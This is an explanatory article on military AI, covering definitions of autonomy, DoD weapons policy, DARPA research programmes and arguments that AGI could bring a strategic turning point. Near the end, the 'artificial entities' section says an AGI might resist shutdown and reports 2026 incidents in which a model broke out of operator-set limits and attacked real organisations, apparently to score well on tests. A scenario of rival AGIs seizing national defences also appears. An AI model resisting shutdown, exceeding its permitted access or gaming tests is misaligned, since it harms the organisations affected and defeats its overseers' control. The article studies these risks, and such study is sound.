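# Artificial General Intelligence as a Goal of Military Research, and the Rise of Autonomy in Military AI

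## What "narrow", "general" and "autonomous" mean in military AI

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human perception, judgement or planning, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite image, steering a drone that has lost its radio link, sorting intelligence reports or proposing a plan of attack. Most of these systems do one job. Since the 1980s, defence research agencies have also funded work on machines with much broader abilities, because they expect war to produce situations that no collection of single-purpose programs will handle. The broadest such machine would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system able to do any intellectual task a person can. Planners and researchers disagree about whether armed forces need AGI, whether today's autonomous weapons lead toward it, and how much commanders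 should let a more capable machine decide.

Part of that disagreement is about words. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) asks people to drop the term "AI" from military debates wherever they can and name the system they mean. It surveys software that recommends targets, weapons that guide themselves over the last stretch after losing contact with an operator, drone swarms, logistics programs and tools for office paperwork, and argues that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. An objection to face recognition at a checkpoint, for example, has little bearing on a program that orders spare parts.

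### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and AGI

A narrow AI system does one task or a small family of tasks. One example is the face-recognition software that Clearview AI has offered to Ukraine. Wood and colleagues report that, by the company's count, the software draws on 10 billion images, 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Despite having all this data for matching faces, it cannot do an unrelated task such as reading a map.

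A narrow AI system can beat the best humans at a difficult task. JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the US government, used chess and Go to illustrate this in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the US Department of Defense (DoD). People had long supposed that chess called for subtle human strategy, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a modest stock of chess knowledge and an enormous amount of fast, blind search. A *New York Times* article that year predicted that a computer victory over a human champion at Go would be a sign of machine intelligence approaching the real thing. Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining deep neural networks (programs that learn patterns from large sets of examples) with massive search and reinforcement learning (learning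 by trial and error against a score). JASON found no breakthrough in general machine cognition in either system. Both were specialised machines that succeeded at a task people had taken as a marker of general intelligence, which is a reason for caution whenever a military system beats a human expert at something difficult.

A general-purpose model is an existing model, usually a large language model, that can do many kinds of task without engineers rebuilding it for each. It can translate an intercepted message, summarise it, write code to plot where it came from and draft a briefing on it. JASON wrote before such models were in use, when an expert in computer vision might know rather little about language processing. A general-purpose model is not AGI, because it does some tasks badly and AGI would have to do every kind of task that a person can.

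Two things blur the line between narrow and general AI in the military setting. First, some products combine narrow components behind a single screen. The software company Palantir describes its data platform MetaConstellation as having vision models that track vehicles and structures, language software that parses text, further models for other sensor feeds, and an interface where users type questions in plain English. To an officer using it, this may look like one broad intelligence, but specialised parts do much of the work, and a new kind of task may well require a new part. Second, the phrase "general-purpose technology" causes confusion. Wood and colleagues quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, an enabling technology with many applications. His comparison is about the field as a whole, and would hold even if every AI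 system were narrow.

Definitions of AGI differ, even within JASON's one report. In the summary, AGI research seeks machines that can "successfully perform any task that a human might do", which seems to include physical work such as loading a shell or stitching a wound. In the introduction, the standard is "any intellectual task that a human being can", wording that the panel took from Wikipedia. The same sentence also describes AGI as capable of sustaining long-term goals and intent, and a page later the panel equates autonomy in the AGI sense with the ability to set independent goals. A machine that could do all the intellectual work of a headquarters, but only when asked, would meet the standard of intellectual tasks and fail the standard of independent goals. The difference matters a great deal for military purposes, because a planner who worries about surprise wants breadth of ability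 but is very unlikely to want a weapon that sets its own goals. The wording about intellectual tasks is more useful because it concerns what a system can do rather than its motives.

Some researchers define intelligence without counting tasks. Pei Wang, in one of the definitions of AI collected by Wood and colleagues, describes it as a capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Those conditions are close to what soldiers call the fog of war, and a system might have much of this capacity without being able to do everything a person can.

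A list of tasks also gives no fixed border between narrow and general AI. JASON discussed a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player, and noted that no machine in 2017 could say whether a certain passer-by was going to put money in the musician's bag. The panel suggested that people might still think this required general intelligence, but conceded that there was no clear dividing line and that an ordinary neural network might discuss the question plausibly with enough data on human behaviour. Language models that accept images now routinely attempt such questions.

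### Two meanings of "autonomy"

In the same study, JASON pointed out that the word "autonomy" is used for two different ideas. One is freedom of will or action, which humans have and which, according to the panel, AGI would also have. A being that is autonomous in this sense sets its own goals. In the other sense, which is close to "automatic", a machine is autonomous if it responds to sensor data by following a set of rules, possibly a complicated one, without a person working the controls.

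The panel's examples were all of the prosaic kind. The X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft about the size of a strike fighter, could take off from and land on a carrier and refuel in the air. Sea Hunter, a 130-foot unmanned trimaran, was meant to trail quiet diesel-electric submarines. The SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry for the demilitarized zone, can demand a spoken password and, if the answer is wrong, fire rubber bullets or live ammunition. People set the sentry's purpose of guarding a border, and the machine carries it out. JASON added that DoD's talk of "autonomous weapons" might be deepening public confusion about whether machines choose their own purposes. The panel also looked at five key elements of a possible "Third Offset Strategy", through which DoD hoped to gain an advantage over rival powers of similar strength. JASON judged that none of the five, which included networked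 autonomous weapons, depended on future advances in AGI.

The distinction works well for weapons like these, but less well for agents, which are general-purpose models that plan and take a series of actions with tools toward a goal they have been given. An agent ordered to find out why a convoy is late may set itself a dozen intermediate objectives that no person wrote down, such as querying one database or writing a script to compare two others. A person still sets the overall goal, so the agent isn't autonomous in the sense of having its own purposes, but "following a set of rules" is a poor description of what it does. In military usage, autonomy nearly always means how far a system carries out a task without human input, and an agent can be highly autonomous in that sense.

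### Generality, autonomy and authority

Even in its ordinary sense, autonomy is a separate scale from generality and authority. Generality is how many kinds of task a system can do. Autonomy is how long it can work without human input. Authority is what the system is allowed to decide or do on its own, and delegation is the act of granting that authority. Engineers can test generality and autonomy on a range or in a laboratory, but the organisation that owns the system sets its authority, and a commander can change it with an order without changing the software.

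A warship's automatic close-in gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is the last defence against an incoming missile. Its radar detects a fast object, and its computer works out the track, determines whether the object is a threat, aims the gun and opens fire. The system ranks near the bottom in generality because it can only shoot down things that fly at the ship. Its autonomy is high because, once the crew have put it in automatic mode, nobody needs to touch it between detection and firing. It also has limited but lethal authority, since it may fire without further approval, though only at objects close to the ship that fit a set profile. The crew grant that permission in advance because a missile may leave them only seconds to react.

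A language model that drafts plans is almost the reverse. It is a form of decision support, software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person keeps the formal decision. Such software dates back to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. According to Wood and colleagues, it can generate, compare and rank courses of action, the candidate plans that a staff gives a commander, and vendors now advertise language models that also write the briefings and reports. A model that can suggest three ways to get a brigade across a river could also translate a prisoner's letter or check a fuel budget, so its generality is high. Its autonomy is low, because it writes for a minute and then waits for the next request. It has no authority, because a commander must approve a plan before any soldiers move. Engineers could turn the model into an agent that spends hours consulting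 maps, weather records and supply tables before it reports back, which would make it much more autonomous but still give it no authority.

A decision-support system formally has no authority, but Wood and colleagues list several ways it can distort its user's judgement. These include framing effects, where the way a choice is presented changes what the user chooses, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. A commander who approves every draft without reading it has in practice given the system some authority, even if no order records the transfer.

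### The loop, and Directive 3000.09

Military writers often describe human control by a person's place in a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve the action. With a human on the loop, the machine goes ahead while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop will not fire, but one with a human on the loop will.

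US targeting doctrine now contains a version of this contrast. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The second phrase describes a human on the loop without using the term. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", but "in the loop" means little until someone specifies the decision. A sailor who switches on a close-in gun is in the loop for the decision to defend the ship and, at best, on the loop for each shot.

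*DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's standing policy, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It avoids terms such as "human in the loop" and sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Within that class, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

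A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in at the end, provided that the operator keeps the choice of target. The classification depends heavily on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not tanks of a particular model in general. A missile that an operator sends against one formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile with the same seeker and orders to search an area for any tank of that model is autonomous, because it selects its own targets. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous although nobody guides them after launch, partly because crews must fire them in such a way that the seeker, when it switches on, will most probably have only the chosen target in view.

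The close-in gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The directive exempts such weapons from its special senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and target materiel rather than people. The directive does not cover the plan-drafting model, because it is not a weapon system. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines.

None of these definitions refers to artificial intelligence or to generality. A gun with decades-old fire-control logic can be an autonomous weapon, while a missile with the best neural network available can be semi-autonomous. The Department of Defense does address AI in its ethical principles, which the directive repeats. They require that AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses" and pass tests within those uses. This requirement is easy to meet for a close-in gun but awkward for a general-purpose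 model, which is attractive because nobody has to fix its uses beforehand.

This wording dates from January 2023 and may not last. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that wrote the original 2012 directive, described the 2023 version, its first major update, in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue another update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary, still treating the 2023 text as the Pentagon's core policy and warning against a hurried revision. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

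### A claim in three steps

The expectation that military AI is heading toward AGI, and that machines will decide more as a result, involves three steps: military systems grow more general, which lets them act for longer without a person, which in turn leads armed forces to give them more to decide.

Each link in this chain could fail. The close-in gun has had high autonomy and lethal authority for decades with almost no generality, so armed forces could keep acquiring weapons that act alone for longer periods without getting closer to AGI. The planning model could become far more general and still have no authority to order a truck out of a depot. Autonomy and delegation can also have other causes. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, which is a reason to make the drone autonomous even if its abilities are limited. Crews let the close-in gun fire without their approval because they cannot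 react in time, not because it has broad understanding. Evidence that autonomy and delegation are both increasing would therefore not establish the chain unless it also showed that generality was driving them.

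## The view that dependable autonomy needs general intelligence

An engineering argument supports the first step of that chain, from more general systems to longer independent action. The Pentagon's research and engineering office made this argument in 2016 in the statement of work for its study by JASON, which printed the text as an appendix. The office wrote that recent successes such as marine survey robots, self-driving cars, robot vacuum cleaners and planetary probes worked reasonably well in structured settings, but showed very little robustness or adaptability in the "unstructured, open-world, uncertain environments" critical to DoD. It argued that DoD would need a science of "general machine intelligence or Artificial General Intelligence" to build agents that could work in many environments and deal with both friendly and hostile intelligences.

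The office used "general intelligence" to mean the ability to acquire knowledge, represent it, reason with it and communicate with other intelligent agents. This is a looser standard than the ability to do any intellectual task a person can. The office asked JASON whether researchers had made the necessary breakthroughs, and JASON answered that they generally had not. The case for wanting a machine with general intelligence doesn't depend on that answer, because it is based on how existing systems fail.

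### How a trained system fails

To train a network to recognise vehicles, engineers collect thousands of pictures labelled "tank", "truck" or "bus" and adjust the network's internal values until its answers match the labels. They then test it on pictures they kept out of training and report the accuracy. JASON warned that the data may not represent the real world well enough. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so if photographers took them all in a dry summer, the score measures only how well the network does in those conditions.

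Then the surroundings change. Snow covers the vehicles, or crews drape them with branches, and the patterns that the network relied on vanish or turn up on the wrong object. The network gives an answer anyway. In the last stage of a standard classifier, a formula called softmax turns the raw score z of each known category into a probability p:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to one across the categories the engineers chose. Suppose a picture of a snow-covered haystack gets a raw score of 6 for "truck" and 1 each for "tank" and "bus". The formula gives "truck" a probability of about 99%, because the result depends only on how the three scores compare, not on how far the picture is from anything in the training set. Engineers can add an "unknown" category or a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to design it around kinds of unfamiliarity that somebody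 has thought of. An operator who sees 99% has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Engineers call this weakness brittleness. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation CNA, Ilachinski (2020) described Go programs that beat any human but play badly if the board gains one row or column. He also cited a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, a scene missing from its training set, and hit it, killing the driver. Systems can also be made to fail through adversarial attacks, which he described as changes to an image too small for a person to notice. An enemy in war has good reason to look for such failures, which happen by chance on public roads.

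Retraining on the new cases usually fixes a particular failure, but only after it has happened. JASON added that some errors are much worse than others, and that commercial experience shows how hard it is to anticipate the bad ones.

### Why rules run out

Engineers could in principle write explicit instructions for a situation missing from the training data, but they can overlook situations too. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for DoD, gives the example of a radar. Its designers meant it to track aircraft automatically through any manoeuvre and to ignore decoys. In a then-recent conflict, the opposing side, which owned the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four that fanned out in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar's computer jittered around the middle of the group until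 it lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but the crews had no way to program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test new software and fly it out to the radar sites, which took several days even as a crash programme.

Nobody can write all the rules beforehand because there are too many possible situations. If a planner describes a situation by ten features, such as weather, terrain, time of day, type of target, nearby civilians and state of the radio link, and each feature has five possible values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. An engineer who wrote one rule a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 81 years to cover them, and an eleventh feature would multiply the work by five. Testing has the same problem. Ilachinski noted that nobody can specify or exhaustively test all the states of a complex environment.

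The figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a single rule can settle many combinations. The rule "never fire when civilians are close" fixes one feature at one value and settles 1,953,125 cases, whatever the values of the other features. Only features that interact need separate treatment. But the figure also greatly understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the planner has already listed every feature that matters. The fan of four aircraft was something the radar's designers hadn't considered at all, rather than a rare combination of things they had. An enemy also chooses which cases to present, so a system that handles 99% of combinations may face only the other 1% for a whole day.

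A human radar operator would probably have coped, because people know roughly what pilots are trying to do. People who hold this view conclude that a machine needs similarly broad knowledge and the ability to reason with it. This conclusion is the weakest step in the argument, because the examples show only that a machine acting alone in an open environment must handle what its designers didn't foresee, not that it must be able to do every kind of intellectual work. A radar that could recognize an unfamiliar situation and learn a new tactic wouldn't need unrelated abilities, such as drafting a treaty.

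Commanders can also get dependable behaviour by confining a machine to a setting that engineers can describe fully, such as the small patch of sky covered by a close-in gun, or by having a person take over when something odd happens. Confining the machine rules out many uses. Human takeover needs a working radio link, and DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the web page of a programme described below, gives jamming and signal delay as the main reasons to move beyond remote control. DARPA wrote there that autonomous machines must reach "far greater levels of intelligence" before they can supplement human fighters. The argument for general intelligence is therefore strongest for machines that are out of contact in places nobody has described to them.

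### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

DARPA used the radar story to justify a programme of "adaptive, intelligent systems". In the 1983 plan, it estimated the cost at about $600 million over five years and chose three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help an aircraft carrier group manage its battles. DARPA deliberately picked demanding applications because it expected them to spur the development of vision, speech, language and reasoning software and the chips to run it.

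The programme spent $1,000,417,775.68, according to accounts DoD released to the historian Alex Roland. In *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, Roland and Shiman (2002) concluded that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. Much of the money had purposes other than machine intelligence. Of the $295 million planned for the first three fiscal years, DARPA assigned $159 million to a technology base that combined AI software with chips and computer architecture, $79 million to shared infrastructure and only $48 million to the military applications.

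The self-driving vehicle had the most trouble with open surroundings. Time reported during its development that the $900,000 prototype mistook shadows for logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got confused at intersections. Its vision system alone would need nearly 10 billion instructions a second, about ten times what supercomputers could then execute. More computing power didn't solve the problem. According to Roland and Shiman, researchers never found a way to consistently assemble the millions of data points into a coherent picture of the scene. DARPA dropped the vehicle, but its successors at Carnegie Mellon University continued as research machines and became far more capable.

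Projects with a well-defined job did better. The battle management work gave the US Navy two expert systems for planning and analysis, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. DART, a program that planned the loading of military transport, reportedly helped the American effort in the 1991 Gulf War enough to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. The pilot's assistant was a partial success, with useful components but no finished product.

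The part of the programme closest to general intelligence was the generic expert system. DARPA wanted a single shell that could take in knowledge from any field and apply several methods of reasoning to it, including chains of logic and reasoning with uncertain facts. Roland and Shiman found that researchers had developed many of the component capabilities but could not connect them in one shell, and they counted expert systems and vision among the programme's greatest disappointments. By the early 1990s DARPA had turned its attention to high-performance computing. The decade's results are good evidence that broad machine intelligence was much harder to build than DARPA had expected. They are weaker evidence on whether open environments require it, since the vehicle failed just as the engineering argument predicts.

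### Three waves and AI Next

DARPA returned to the argument in new terms in the 2010s. In 2015 DARPA's John Launchbury began to talk about "three waves" of AI, partly to put the agency's research in context, as he recalled in the abstract of a later talk, Galois' *The Trajectory of AI*. The first wave was knowledge that experts wrote down by hand, as in tax software. The second was machine learning from large datasets. The third, which was still emerging, would consist of systems that adapt to context. In *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Highnam (2018) dated the first wave to the 1960s through the 1980s and the second from the 1990s onward, and summed up the three waves as "describe", "recognize" and "explain".

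In this scheme, the first wave has the problem of rules and the second has the problem of training data. Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, launched AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion, in September 2018. DARPA (2018) quoted him as saying that the training of current machines had to cover every eventuality, which was costly and ultimately impossible. The agency wanted machines that would recognise new situations, adapt to them and work as partners in solving problems. In these statements DARPA used the term "contextual reasoning" rather than AGI, but its argument was the same as in the 2016 statement of work.

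Walker described the $2 billion as a five-year plan comprising all of DARPA's AI investments, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, so it was not a budget specifically for general intelligence. Possible projects included vetting a security clearance in a week, approving a piece of software for use in a day and reducing the electricity that AI consumes. When the AI Next campaign began, DARPA had more than 20 programmes trying to advance AI beyond existing machine learning and more than 60 that applied AI to something else, such as sharing radio bandwidth or patching software. By the following March the counts were more than 24 and more than 55, according to *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, the deputy director's testimony to a Senate subcommittee (Highnam, 2019). By these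 counts, research aimed at broader reasoning made up between a quarter and a third of the programmes, although its share of the money may have been quite different because programmes differ in size. DARPA now lists AI Next as complete.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

Two programmes from this period pursued specific parts of general intelligence. Lifelong Learning Machines, which DARPA announced in 2017, focused on learning after deployment. A neural network stores what it knows in numerical weights. Training it on a second task changes the weights that the first task relied on, and performance on the first can collapse, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A drone that learned to fly in smoke might lose its skill in clear air. DARPA's programme page, *Lifelong Learning Machines*, describes the aim as a system that becomes more expert as it works, stays within safety limits and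 applies old skills to new situations.

HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, had some success with replay, in which a network revisits earlier experience while it learns something new. Pilly (2019) reported in *Lifelong learning machines (L2M)* that over a series of six tasks, the network's loss, a measure of its errors, rose by 134% without replay and by less than 2% with it. In its final report, HRL Laboratories (2022) described the broader goal of a "general-purpose scalable autonomous system" that would keep improving during deployment and adapt safely to new tasks.

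According to *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (2022), the programme's evaluators saw systems for self-driving cars, strategy games and simulated drones, which differed so much in their tasks and lifetimes that measuring them was an immediate problem. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), a follow-up with five case studies, proposed a common set of measures and used it to quantify two trade-offs. One was between keeping old skills and acquiring new ones, and the other was between learning from few examples and learning robustly. Both matter to soldiers, who would like a machine to learn a new enemy tactic after seeing it once without forgetting or misapplying what it already knows.

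Adaptability removes one source of undependable behaviour but adds another, because a weapon that learns in the field can change after its last test. This also makes approval harder, since the weapon in use may no longer be quite the one that testers approved.

### Machine Common Sense

The second programme, Machine Common Sense, began in October 2018. Highnam told the senators that the "real breakthrough" in AI would not come until machines could acquire common sense, and that without it they would remain powerful but limited tools. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) described a four-year project in three areas: intuitive physics (why an elephant won't fit through a doorway), intuitive psychology (why people walking into a restaurant are likely to be hungry), and the basic facts an average adult should know.

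DARPA tried two methods. One group of researchers would build models that learn from experience as infants do, and would use milestones from developmental psychology to judge whether the models could predict what happens next, learn from experience, and solve problems. The other group would assemble a store of common knowledge by reading the web, and test it with questions about language and images.

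Some of the work produced better robots. DARPA (2022) reported that systems trained only in simulation had improved at grasping objects and adapting to obstacles. Results on the deeper goal were poorer. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023) compared what babies understand about other people's actions with what neural networks learn, and found that the networks failed to capture the infants' knowledge. Those networks are now several generations old, so the result describes the state of the research at the time rather than the abilities of current models. An ISI seminar discussed an evaluation of the programme after it ended, and its title, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, explicitly links this line of defence research to AGI.

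### How much of the money goes to general intelligence

The best public figures for DoD as a whole are also a few years old. In *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020) cited a fiscal 2021 request of $1.7 billion for autonomy and $800 million for AI. From the previous year's budget books, which cover basic, applied and advanced research, they found that a large portion of military AI research went toward making robots and unmanned vehicles more autonomous. AI research unrelated to autonomy received a much smaller share. None of these figures lists general intelligence separately, and purchases of drones and autonomous weapons fall under a different budget.

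Konaev and colleagues also found no mention of robustness, reliability or similar qualities in the descriptions of most research programmes on autonomy and AI. This weakens the view that DoD has been paying for general intelligence in order to get dependable machines.

A more recent claim that the US Army is pursuing AGI is weaker than it looks. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Army had organised its AI research to develop a "general purpose thinking machine". But its source, Colonel Isaac Faber, director of the Army's AI integration centre, was describing AI as an academic field in the quoted remarks. He said researchers were trying to create such a machine and their work happened to produce useful things in the meantime. DoD was interested in those useful things.

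AGI has been a goal of military research in a limited sense. The Pentagon's research office named it as a scientific need in 2016, and DARPA has funded work on several of its supposed ingredients over four decades. In the public record, most of the effort has gone to particular tasks. In 2017, JASON described AGI as a small research area in both number of researchers and funding. The panel had seen only unclassified basic research, so it could not rule out a larger secret effort.

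### When the leading laboratories are commercial

In 1983 one DARPA office could plan to advance an entire field of computing. By 2017 JASON was reporting that only large organisations with huge datasets and banks of processors could do some of the most advanced research. The companies that build general-purpose models now lead that research, and several of them openly pursue AGI. Armed forces may therefore acquire more general machines whether or not defence researchers set out to create them. Computer scientists at the Air Force Research Laboratory, for instance, built a chatbot called NIPRGPT to bring generative AI onto the Pentagon's unclassified networks, and US Central Command copied its code onto a secret network. One of the chatbot's builders said that many people used it for basic drudgery.

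A commercial lead doesn't guarantee the kind of generality sought in the 2016 statement. JASON observed that meeting 80% of a need is sometimes enough in the commercial market, but many military uses require the other 20% too. The panel imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver. The convoy would do well on a highway, but it would also have to cope with traffic lights that change halfway along the column, flat tyres, refuelling and a wrong turn that forces all the trucks to reverse. A company whose customers mostly want help with documents and code has little reason to pay for the last 20% of a military problem, and it lacks the data to train a model for it. Defence research would still have to do that work, even if it never funded another general architecture.

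### The record, and what language models change

DARPA twice set out to build machines that cope with the unexpected, and both times the clearest gains were in specific tasks. The first programme advanced transport planning and speech recognition, and the later ones advanced robot grasping. Sceptics can argue from this record that pursuing a grand theory of intelligence is a wasteful way to get narrow results. They have a point, but the narrow results depended partly on the broader ambition. Roland and Shiman describe DARPA's applications as a way of selling research whose results nobody could predict, and a programme that had set out only to load transport aircraft would probably not have funded speech recognition too.

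Later developments give defenders of the view a better reply. General-purpose models are roughly equivalent to the single shell that Strategic Computing tried and failed to build for use in any field. Such a model can usually explain why two people shouting at each other are probably having an argument, which was one of DARPA's examples of common sense in 2018. This progress is also a reason to give less weight to forecasts made before these models. In October 2020, Ilachinski suggested that deep learning might already have reached diminishing returns and that true AGI was decades away at best. His suggestion about deep learning has not held up, which is a reason to be less sure of his AGI forecast.

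In 1983 the radar crews understood what the enemy was doing but could not turn that understanding into software. A crew today could describe the new tactic in plain English to a model that writes code and perhaps have a draft correction within the hour, although someone would still need to test it before trusting it against live aircraft. This would shorten the delay without requiring a machine as versatile as a person.

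A machine operating alone when something unexpected happens must first detect that its picture of the situation is wrong, and broad knowledge doesn't ensure that it will. A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and the builder of NIPRGPT said that senior leaders distrusted the chatbot for that reason. David Moore, a developmental scientist who worked on the evaluation of Machine Common Sense, discussed a related doubt in *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?*, an episode of the podcast Human Centered. Its producers wrote in the summary that language models still lacked a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without words or further training. Models have improved a good deal since then, but that ability is a fair criterion for this view, and a stricter one than breadth, because a system could pass examinations in fifty subjects and still give a haystack a 99%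 chance of being a truck.

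## The view that armed forces must prepare for AGI as a strategic turning point

The case for preparing armed forces for AGI rests on rivalry between states, and people can accept it while doubting that a drone or a radar needs general intelligence. The first country to have AGI, or to reorganise its forces around it, might gain an advantage that others could not reverse. If so, planners have to start before anyone knows whether or when AGI will arrive. Most of the advantage would come from software that writes code, does research and finds weaknesses in enemy networks, so the argument doesn't depend on whether robots can operate in snow and smoke.

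### How AGI might give one side a decisive lead

Training an AI model is expensive, but its owner can then run as many copies as the available chips allow, whereas a country needs decades to raise and educate each top programmer. Jim Mitre leads work on global and emerging risks at RAND, a US research organisation. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of humans. The owner of such a workforce could search for flaws in all the software a rival uses.

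The copies could also work on AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Its labour would equal that of a million researchers, but experiments also need chips and time, so progress wouldn't speed up a millionfold. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. This could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

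Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that might follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their critical infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation, because its AI could locate hidden submarines and mobile launchers or run an effective missile defence.

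The military value of reaching AGI first depends on how much progress the leader makes before a rival catches up. If AI progress speeds up tenfold, a country with a six-month lead gains five years' worth of progress at the old pace before its rival reaches the same starting point. If progress doesn't speed up, it gains only six months, less time than most armed forces need to field a new radio. The lead may also be shrinking. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which puts the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, since the United States was the only country to have it for four years after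 1945 and still could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from Marine Corps University Press, presents the most dramatic version of the argument in a military publication. In its opening scenario, an American AGI takes control of US defences in May 2030, a Chinese AGI treats this as a threat and responds within 12 hours, and the two destroy nearly all advanced technology on Earth. Zweibelson uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, and so skips the step from one to the other, which most needs an argument. A machine as able as a good staff officer would be very useful to a headquarters, but it would not by itself make nuclear missiles harmless.

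Uncertainty about all this is not a reason to do nothing. Armed forces take years to write doctrine, train officers and buy equipment, so a force that waited for proof would probably finish too late. Suppose a planner gives AGI a probability p of arriving within the planning period, and thinks that preparation would avert a loss R if it did. Preparation is worth its cost C when

C < p × R

With p at 10% and R at $10 billion, DoD could justify spending up to $1 billion. Exercises, intelligence collection and a committee of serving officials cost far less than that, while a crash programme to build AGI costs far more. A crash programme can also make the losses worse, because a rival that notices it may attack it or start its own. The same reasoning therefore supports planning for AGI much more strongly than racing to build it.

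### RAND's five problems

Mitre's testimony drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd, which sorted the dangers of AGI into five problems.

**Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its owner a decisive new capability. Mitre gave the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", which would find and exploit so many weaknesses at once that the victim could not strike back in cyberspace. Such a capability would upset the military balance in important regions and encourage others to race. But the attacker would have to trust a weapon it could never test against the real target, and a victim with missiles could still retaliate with them.

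**Systemic shifts.** AGI might also shift the balance of power more slowly, by changing what works in war. Forces that search might gain an advantage over forces that hide, large numbers of cheap weapons might beat a few precise ones, and central command might become more or less effective than letting local commanders decide. Mitre relied here on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first, so a country could come second in the race to build AGI and still gain more from it than the country that built it first.

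**Empowered nonexperts.** A capable model might act as a "malicious mentor" that explains, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon such as virulent malware. Mitre said that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he expected AI agents and other advances to lower the practical barriers too.

**Artificial entities.** An AGI might have enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, and it might resist being switched off if its goals differed from those of its operators. Part of this problem has already appeared without AGI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which a leading model broke out of the limits its operators had set and attacked the systems of real organisations. The models were apparently trying to score well on tests rather than pursuing goals of their own.

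The pursuit of AGI could itself cause a war, because a state that expects to fall permanently behind a rival has a motive to strike early. Governments may act on what they believe about a rival's progress even when they are wrong, so this risk would exist even if AGI were impossible, as long as enough leaders believed it was possible.

In a talk after his testimony, summarised by NSI (2025), Mitre stressed that work on one problem can make another worse. For example, a government that rushes to build a wonder weapon gives its rivals more cause for alarm. Restricting access to its best models to keep them from terrorists also makes it harder for its own officers to learn to use them. Mitre recommended fairly modest steps in a video that accompanied the testimony. He said officials should understand the current technology, let military users experiment with it on proper networks, and plan for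 contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough.

### Deterrence by sabotage

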